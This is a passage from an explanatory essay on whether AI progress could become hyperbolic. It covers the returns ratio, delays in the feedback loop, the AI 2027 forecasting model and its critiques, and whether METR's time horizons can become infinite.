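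He estimates the ratio for tasks from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do all research tasks shorter than its horizon, and finds from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He counts only the part of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, and gets a ratio of 3.45. The ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. When he varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios are above 1 in 49% of cases.

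Tadepalli says this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose and leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of cases, so forecasters who follow METR's chart for signs of a singularity may be watching the wrong quantity. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is shorter than the 131 days he used, but growth in time horizons accounts for almost none of the uncertainty in his calculation, while growth in efficiency accounts for 45%.

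Companies could also respond to a shortage of computing power by buying more. That takes capital, and factories and data centres take years to build, which is why most of these models hold computing power constant. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, find that reinvestment produces a singularity only if doubling capital more than doubles the return on it, and even then only above some starting level. Sandberg describes a growth model with a weaker requirement, in which capital and past inventions both contribute to research and can produce a singularity together when neither could alone. A loop that includes capital is therefore possible, but it would be slower than one that runs through software.

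The loop also depends on whether companies use their AI systems to improve AI or for other work, which might include serving customers or checking the safety of new models. Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share to other work only delays the singularity. With λ = 1.40, diverting half the workforce makes the wait about 2.6 times longer. Diverting a share that rises as AI improves can remove the singularity. With GovAI's values, diverting 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable would leave only exponential growth. Something similar happened to population growth when richer families stopped having more children.

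### How much AI research AI does

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the work at the companies that build them. GovAI reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, they did 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% that March. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' running time for every day of human work. Gaps remained, such as GPT-6's failure on some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

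These figures show that the feedback exists and how much of the work AI does now, but they don't measure r, which depends on how much faster progress becomes when AI does more of the work. A day of an agent's running time may produce much more or much less than a day of human work. A company could automate nearly all its coding and still have an r of 0.8, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. The companies were also adding computing power throughout this period, so the AI researchers may not have caused any speedup in progress.

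Suppose, in Tadepalli's model, that AI did 26% of all research tasks instantly and at no cost, and people moved to the rest. Research would be at most 1.35 times faster if no task could substitute for another, and at most about 2.2 times faster with his preferred value for how far tasks can substitute for one another. Either speed-up would be valuable but not yet enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. GovAI, citing work by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, likewise judges that the gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

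Better data would help more than better equations. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but it has published only the totals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists two measurements that researchers still need to make. One is whether AI progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when the feedback loop includes the wider economy. The other is the return to research when growth is not steady, as it would not be in an explosion. The quick method for estimating r fails under those conditions.

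Jafari and colleagues propose a more direct test: plot the logarithm of AI's rate of improvement against the logarithm of its ability. The slope is p, so a slope above 1 would indicate hyperbolic growth. The result depends on how one builds the scale of ability, although they say it doesn't, for the same reason that p has no definite value for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test also can't separate feedback from other causes of a steep slope. If a company doubled its computing power every six months and AI improved faster as a result, the slope might exceed 1 even if people did all the research.

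### A test for any technology

Before fitting a hyperbola to any technology, a forecaster can check whether progress in that technology supplies the input that limits further progress.

| Technology | What limits the next advance | Does progress supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Razor blades | Thinner parts and development money | No |
| Speed of travel | New kinds of engine | Hardly at all |
| World population before the 1960s | People to have ideas | Yes, as long as higher output led to more births |
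| Computer chips | Engineers and factories | Partly, because better chips run better design tools |
| AI, if research labour is scarce | Researchers | Yes |
| AI, if experiments are scarce | Computing power | Only slowly, through revenue and better chips |

A technology benefits much from its own progress only if it supplies an input that limits further progress, not one that is already plentiful. For decades, faster chips have helped engineers design new chips, but people have still done most of the work, and companies have needed many more engineers to keep up the pace.

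If the technology has this feedback, the forecaster still has to show that r is above 1, since feedback that is too weak gives growth that slows down. Whether the technology has the feedback can also change. If AI systems did all the work of researchers, labour would become abundant, and whatever remained scarce, most likely computing power, would then limit progress.

An AI company could test whether its progress is limited by labour or by computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues for experiments of this kind. For example, the company could give some research teams ten times as much AI labour as others but the same computing power for experiments. If those teams progressed several times faster, labour would be the limit and the feedback could be strong. If they were hardly faster, more AI researchers would not produce hyperbolic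 growth until the company also found a way to get more out of each experiment.

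## Whether delays in the loop prevent a singularity

Even if AI systems make up for the shortage of researchers that limits progress, engineers still have to design, build and install each improvement before the systems doing the research can use it. The growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, leaves out this delay. In the equation, the growth rate depends on the current value of A, so each improvement immediately starts helping to produce the next. Ord argues that the delay makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach than the equation suggests.

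The assumption that feedback is instant is harmless when the delay is short compared with the time growth takes. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the volume rises in steps of that length and a smooth curve describes it well enough. The assumption can fail for population because people take time to reproduce. By the end of 2025, the 1960 curve had a doubling time of about six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

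### Growth in steps

The time that one pass around a feedback loop takes is its generation time. Ord writes A_n for the level after n passes and T_n for the generation time of the nth pass. Each pass adds an amount that depends on the level already reached,

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

and the nth pass ends at time t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that each pass through the loop takes a year and adds f(A) = A² to it. The level is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million, and after ten years it has 209 digits. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year, but the stepped version never does, because only finitely many passes have happened by any date and each added a finite amount. The same is true if the gains follow a steeper rule or the time per pass varies, as long as that time never falls below some positive minimum.

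Ord's theorem states what a singularity requires. One occurs if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

where ΔA_n is the gain from the nth pass. If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many passes fit into a finite period. If the gains add up to infinity, those passes take A beyond every finite level.

Generation times of 1/2^n years (six months, three months, and so on) add up to one year, so a singularity is possible. Generation times of 1/n years, as in Ord's series of ever-shorter doublings, have no finite total. It takes 12,367 generations to fill ten years and about 272 million to fill twenty. Moravec had found much the same threshold for computers that design their successors. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, there is no singularity, but if it is n² times as fast, there is one after about 1.64 times the length of the first generation.

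If generation times shrink too slowly, larger gains per pass cannot produce a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies a quantity A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four passes, or about 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In another example, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. The quantity becomes infinite after about 101 years, but it gains about 90 in the first 60 years. Whether a curve has a singularity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast it grows over the period a forecaster cares about.

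The theorem also weakens a common test for hyperbolic growth, which is whether doubling times are shrinking. In the A² example, every pass through the loop takes a year, but A doubles more than 21 times in the sixth year, an average of once every 17 days. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from about 210 days to about 110, but this doesn't show that companies are getting around the loop any faster. Ord gives a simpler case, a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date.

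### A floor of three months

The doublings in Solomonoff's argument last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. Suppose each doubling is one pass around the loop and no pass can take less than three months.

| Years from start | No floor | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

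After 3.75 years, growth becomes exponential at 16-fold a year, so there is no longer a singularity date. A forecaster couldn't detect the floor from the data up to that point and would have to know about it from the engineering, as with a distant ceiling.

A floor of a millisecond would remove the singularity just as surely, so the useful question is how far the generation time can fall from its present length. If each pass brings one doubling, the generation time has to shrink by a factor of 2^(p−1) with every doubling of A. The hyperbola can then hold while A grows by a factor of about

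(T_start/T_min)^(1/(p−1))

In the example, p is 2 and the generation time falls eightfold before reaching its floor, so the hyperbola holds over an eightfold range. With GovAI's p of 1.39, it would hold over about a 200-fold range for the same fall in generation time. When feedback is weaker, the generation time takes longer to reach its floor, and the hyperbola holds over a wider range.

### A fixed delay in AI research

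Li and colleagues reach a matching result by putting a delay into the economists' equation. They assume that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a deployment time D, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on the current level:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

where c and k are constants. Substituting B = A^β makes the current level cancel out, leaving

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

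where C combines the constants and r is the returns ratio. For the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start, which are finite, so B stays finite too. Those values then determine the next D months, and so on for ever. No value of r, however large, produces a singularity.

Growth is still far faster than exponential if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a quantity that had grown a thousandfold would reach a millionfold after one doubling and a trillionfold after two. Li and colleagues also prove that there is no singularity when improvements arrive at random. But the proof depends on where they put the delay, and it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect instantly while others are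 delayed.

The long-run rule is of little use for the first year or two, but the equation itself can be used to calculate growth over that period. The table below assumes that A doubled every 4.5 months until AI took over all the research, and sets A to 1 at that point. All three curves start from that growth rate, and p is 1.39 for the hyperbola.

| Months from start | Exponential | Three-month delay | Hyperbola (no delay) |
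|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 28 | 380 |
| 16.65 | 13 | 49 | infinite |

For the first nine months, the hyperbola forecasts the delayed curve better than the exponential does, though only slightly better by the end of that period. After a year, the hyperbola is more than twice as high as the delayed curve, and the exponential is closer. A constant delay of three months would therefore make the hyperbola useful as a forecast only for somewhat less than a tenfold increase.

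### Between exponential and hyperbolic growth

Generation times of 1/n give a kind of growth that the equation with a constant exponent leaves out. Suppose that each pass doubles A. The nth doubling takes 1/n of a year, so the growth rate is then n × ln 2, which is also roughly the natural logarithm of A. This leads to

dA/dt = A log(A)

whose solution, for A0 above 1, is the double exponential A(t) = A0^(e^t). Li and colleagues' delayed curve also becomes a double exponential in the long run.

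In Ord's stepped model, growth normally outpaces every exponential but stays finite. This happens whenever the gains rise more than proportionally with A and the generation time can't shrink to zero. Among smooth equations, such growth looks like a narrow exception.

The equation could also arise without a delay if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Ord later found that Kurzweil had broken the equation down in the same way in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, and he thought long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts growth rates that will look "essentially vertical" before mid-century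 but remain finite.

His reason is weaker than his conclusion, because a double exponential would also outgrow a finite world. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles ten times, A reaches 10^1024. Delays are a better reason to doubt the singularity, because they can make growth fall below the hyperbolic curve while A is still far from any physical limit.

### How short the delays could become

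The loops that might speed up AI research differ enormously in length. Ord estimates that it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. Better methods for a model's main training take months to develop and use. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

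Researchers have studied training more than any other delay in the loop. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, whereas a singularity would require them to get shorter. But companies chose longer runs to get more computing out of their chips, and Epoch AI also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company would do better to wait and start with improved chips and methods.

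This limit would shrink if progress sped up. A run of length L that must finish on a given date uses the technology available when it began. If technology improves at a rate g, the run achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates of yearly progress, threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, give a best length of 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

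Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the main case against treating training time as fixed. Its central estimate is that, without training delays, software has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. To halve training time as well, companies can use one more doubling of software to train an equally good model with half the computing. The pace then doubles every six doublings instead of every five, which lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17. Growth remains hyperbolic, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

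That calculation assumes that training has already been getting shorter as progress sped up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today, but training still takes 30 or 100 days. The table gives the time until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day run at the start | 100-day run at the start |
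|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Part of this slowdown occurs because the versions with retraining use only half of their computing power for research, not because of delay. Forethought describes the exercise as a rough note.

These calculations still produce a singularity because they set no minimum training time. The spreadsheet model treats training as continuous, so each new algorithm helps immediately, and the simpler calculation assumes companies can keep halving the length of a run by spreading the work over more chips. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further ingenuity can't lower. Forethought doesn't expect a real infinity either, so the two positions are closer than they sound. If runs could shrink from three months to two weeks but no further, the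 range formula with six doublings per halving would still give growth of about 70,000-fold before runs reached that minimum. Because the acceleration is so gradual, some other limit could easily come first.

Loops that avoid full retraining are already very fast. VentureBeat describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs the training for about five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. The agent completed 126 experiments in one night. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the program on company data, and Fortune (2026) reports that 37 overnight experiments improved performance by 19%. But the generation time of this loop is longer than five minutes, because the agent proposing the changes stays the same all night. Its discoveries don't produce a better researcher until someone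 uses them to build a new agent.

The coding company Cursor runs a loop that does update the model people use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects users' reactions to the model, adjusts it, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. The published gains are modest. Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. If every cycle improved the model by a tenth of a percent and the gains compounded, it would become nearly six times better in a year, but there is no evidence that they compound like that. The cycle also depends on users' responses, which now come within an hour or so of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks, which would slow the loop as the model improved.

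Ord argues that the shortest loops will run out of gains quickly. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same. Sustained acceleration probably needs the slower loops as well, so their minimum times matter most.

### From a slow exponential to a fast one

Ord's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would start with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall and growth would become super-exponential. Once the generation time was near its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then slow as AI approached some ceiling. The fast exponential depends on each pass multiplying ability by a constant factor. If each pass added a constant amount instead, growth would end up linear.

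A hyperbola could describe only the period in which the generation time is falling. On a long timeline, that period might look like a bend between two exponentials. Such a bend fitted METR's earlier time horizons and most of the long computing trends slightly better than a hyperbola did. This only weakly supports Ord's phases, because growth in METR's time horizons seems to have sped up around 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research.

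Growth could still be dangerous without a singularity, because safety research and governments might not keep up. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. In the example with a three-month floor, growth ends up eight times as fast as during the first doubling.

Because of the delays, forecasters can't use a hyperbola to date a singularity, but growth may still accelerate. A hyperbolic forecast over a short range is reasonable if the generation time is still falling and has a long way to fall. If the generation time is fixed, even a few months of delay can make the hyperbola badly wrong within a year. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of training takes, both for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that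 follows. A few years of these reports would show whether the loop is getting shorter, which can't be determined from benchmark scores or time horizons.

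## Whether the measured quantity can become infinite

Some of the quantities that forecasters measure could become infinite without anything impossible happening, so the common objection that nothing real can become infinite does not rule out every hyperbolic forecast. The objection does hold for numbers of people, transistors or razor blades. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, may be one of the quantities that could become infinite. Forecasters have argued about this since April 2025, when a scenario called AI 2027 appeared with a forecasting model in which the time horizon could become infinite in less than four years.

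### The curve in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, wrote AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass the best people at every mental task by the end of 2027. The accompanying model estimated when a company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the story's date was the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group started writing. The model came later and mostly served to explain the group's reasoning.

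The simpler version of the model used the 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the model calculated when the trend would reach it. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave an exponential trend a probability of 40–45%, and gave about the same probability to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

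The forecasters published this rule in words and computer code. In June 2025 a physicist and blogger, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into an equation. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time taken by n doublings is then

t = T0(1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)) = T0(1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

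Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T0, and taking logarithms gives n. After n doublings, the horizon H is its starting value H0 multiplied by 2^n, so

H(t) = H0(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t* = T0/α.

The rule produces hyperbolic growth, with the same kind of curve as the 1960 population formula, C/(t* − t)^q, where q = −ln 2/ln(1 − α). For α = 0.1, q is 6.58 and the growth exponent p, which equals 1 + 1/q, is 1.15. With the forecasters' central value of 4.5 months for T0, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the start of 2029 if counted from April 2025.

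The formula for t* includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. The table shows how long each trend takes to grow from 15 minutes to various targets, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
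| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

Raising the target from ten years to a million years adds more than six years to the exponential forecast but less than seven months to the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic forecast depends almost entirely on T0 and α. The original model fixed α at 10%, so the forecasters' 80% interval for T0, from 2.5 to 9 months, implies that the measured quantity would become infinite in 25 to 90 months. An α of 5% would double those times. A later version of the model let α vary.

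### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

To demonstrate the problem, a Reddit user changed only the model's starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. On the 10% curve, a horizon that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches 15 minutes after 44 months and becomes infinite a month later.

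The forecasters replied in late 2025 that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They argued that doublings get easier because AI models get more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon already reached, not on the date. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling should take far longer than 4.5 months.

In the growth equation, they are saying k should stay fixed. The first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the measured quantity would become infinite in about 163 years. This answers the 15-nanosecond test well, but it leaves the forecast just as sensitive to α, for which there was very little evidence.

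### Whether there was a reason to expect acceleration

titotal accepted that a curve with a singularity might work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted a reason to use this one. The forecasters had offered four, and titotal found none of them convincing.

The forecasters had argued that progress was accelerating partly because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. On a chart of release dates, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would weaken the case for acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove this argument. The forecasters also cited METR's finding that the doubling time had fallen to 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. The shorter doubling time could equally reflect a one-off gain or a switch to a faster exponential.

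Their third argument was that longer tasks add fewer new difficulties. They guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The 10% rule roughly matches this guess, because each of those steps takes about six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. Neither side had measurements, but titotal doubted the guess because AI models learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

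The forecasters suggested that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, though they were unsure of this at the time. titotal replied that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable constants. One was the forecasters' hyperbola, with an α of 8.4%. The other, called "quadexp", also grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. They fitted the past almost equally well, but for 2030 the hyperbola predicted an infinite horizon and quadexp a horizon of a few months. In the same spirit, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments, and endorsed none of them. The table gives the dates on which they reach the two forecasters' targets.

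| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 hyperbola, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

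### The case for an infinite horizon

By late 2025 the forecasters were more confident in accelerating horizons, and thought their earlier probability should have been above 45%. They no longer relied much on the recent speed-up. Their main argument was the one about superhuman AI, which METR's researchers had also made when they introduced the measure.

A time horizon could become infinite on METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people and so includes only tasks that people can do. An AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds on at least 80% of such tasks at every length. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length could meet that condition without being able to do everything. If the scale instead measured how difficult a task is in itself, an infinite horizon would be absurd, because some tasks will always be too hard.

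The forecasters imagined human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal and so could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. These programmers would have an infinite 80% horizon if they could recognise a successful attempt and the chance per attempt never fell below about 1.6%, however long the task. The forecasters said they weren't sure how task length affects that chance. If it kept falling as tasks got longer, the horizon would stay finite, but they thought this less likely.

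They also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills improves at long tasks of every kind. This is a plausible reason for doublings to get easier, but it gives no value for α. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the 10% rule applied too much acceleration at short horizons.

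The argument about superhuman AI has a similar gap. If the horizon will eventually be infinite, its growth must accelerate at some point, but that could happen very late. The forecasters accepted that growth might stay close to exponential until just before the end. So an infinite endpoint doesn't justify using a hyperbola for the next two years.

### What the corrections did to the forecast

titotal also ran the model backwards and found a mistake. The model assumed that AI assistance already made research 1.1 times as fast, and that this factor would rise to 8.5 (on Lifland's estimate) by the time of the superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down.

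The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant only the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole speed multiplier, which is 1 plus the extra speed. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the model therefore had research going 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87 times, so even the "exponential" option accelerated much too early. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

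After all the corrections, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The predicted wait from April 2025 nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 and said that errors of this size are normal in a young field. That is fair, but the original date was less well supported than its graphs made it appear.

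The forecasters drew the best-known graph of the forecast separately from the model. Each doubling was meant to be 15% shorter than the last, but a programming error gave the curve the wrong shape. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, had cited new AI models that landed near this curve as weak support for AI 2027.

### Infinity in the measure

An infinite time horizon may be possible, but it need not mean that anything else has become infinite. Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists eventually showed that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came only from the choice of coordinates and disappeared in better ones. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remained in any coordinates,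 which makes it an essential singularity.

His example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a machine makes ten mistakes per 1,000 hours, and engineers reduce that number by one every month. The mean time between failures starts at 100 hours, rises to 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is the hyperbola from the worked example at the start, with p = 2, but 100 times larger. Yet the machine improved at a steady rate, and the infinite value means only that it no longer makes mistakes. If the engineers had instead halved the number of mistakes every month, the mean time between failures would have grown exponentially and never become infinite.

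Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Only a scale that fits the whole range into a finite interval, as a percentage does, removes it.

Ord considers METR's time horizon to be somewhat like a mean time between failures. A small change to METR's formula shows how it could become infinite. Suppose that a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but never below some floor f:

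s = f + (1 − f)/(1 + x/h)

Here s is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time x, and h is a constant. With f = 0, this is METR's own curve with b = 1. Setting s to 0.8 and solving for x gives the 80% horizon:

H80 = 0.2h/(0.8 − f)

If h stays constant and the floor f rises from zero by two percentage points a month, the 80% horizon again follows a hyperbola with p = 2 and becomes infinite after 40 months. In the last month, the success rate on extremely long tasks rises from 78% to 80%, a change hardly anyone would notice. The 50% horizon, 0.5h/(0.5 − f), becomes infinite after 25 months, so the singularity date for the same AI differs by 15 months depending on which success rate the forecaster chose.

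Something like a floor may already exist for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software tasks whose goals are clear enough for an AI agent to keep testing its own work. The agent still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but the tests reveal most mistakes before they do lasting damage, so errors don't build up as the task gets longer. The post argues that 50% horizons on such tasks are already growing super-exponentially. On many other tasks, poor judgement limits AI agents, and they often fail to notice their own mistakes. Their horizon could therefore become infinite for one kind of task while staying at hours or days for another.

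Ord argues that an AI with an infinite METR horizon might still be less intelligent than a person. It could lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, because METR's tasks don't test for these. Another AI could also be much better at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with less computing power. A longer horizon wouldn't necessarily speed up AI research either, since it measures how long a task a model can handle, not how quickly the model works. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion.

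### Which quantities can become infinite

Forecasters can check this before they fit a curve.

| Quantity | Can it become infinite? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, share of code written by AI | No | They cannot exceed 100% |
| Speed of travel | No | Nothing travels faster than light |
| People, transistors, AI researchers | No | Each one needs matter and energy |
| Efficiency of AI software | No | Every task takes some computing |
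| Mean time between failures | Yes | Failures can fall to zero |
| Time horizon | Yes, in principle | Success can stop falling as tasks get longer |

A hyperbola is least suited to a quantity with a fixed maximum, because the maximum is known in advance and is often close. For example, a test score of 50% reaches its maximum after doubling once.

Quantities limited by physical resources can have very high ceilings. An AI civilisation confined to the solar system would still have enormous room to grow, because our galaxy has about 200 billion stars. Ord expects nearer limits to matter first. Silicon chips, neural networks and training data each have their own limits, which may be far below what physics allows. It is always wrong to forecast that these quantities will become infinite, however high their ceilings are.

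For time horizons and times between failures, the curve might be right all the way to infinity, so the usual objection that the measured quantity must stay finite does not rule it out. But the singularity date is less interesting for these quantities, because from that date the measure cannot be used to tell a good system from a better one.

### How the forecasters changed their model

The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), keeps the accelerating horizon and holds that the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", though users can choose an exponential instead. The model relates the horizon to effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in training methods. The horizon becomes infinite at some level of effective compute, so the date depends on how quickly companies reach that level. Ability itself stays finite,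 because the model's intelligence explosion levels off at the limits of intelligence. The model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, mainly because it assumes that AI will speed up research less in the meantime.

The result still depended heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing how much easier each doubling gets could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

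AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one and shortened the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, rather than on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they describe the time horizon as having "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how strongly horizons should accelerate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which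 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

With so few doublings, the shape of the curve makes little difference to the wait. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, the wait would be 18 months instead of 21. The same assumption had a larger effect for a ten-year time horizon in the 2025 model, where it cut the wait from 73 months to 37. Uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low.

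The August update also included revenue as a third measure. For the first time, it accounted for how long companies need to retrain their models, which made very fast explosions less likely. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### The update of November 2026

Three months later, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured in points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR guessed that AI was responsible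 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

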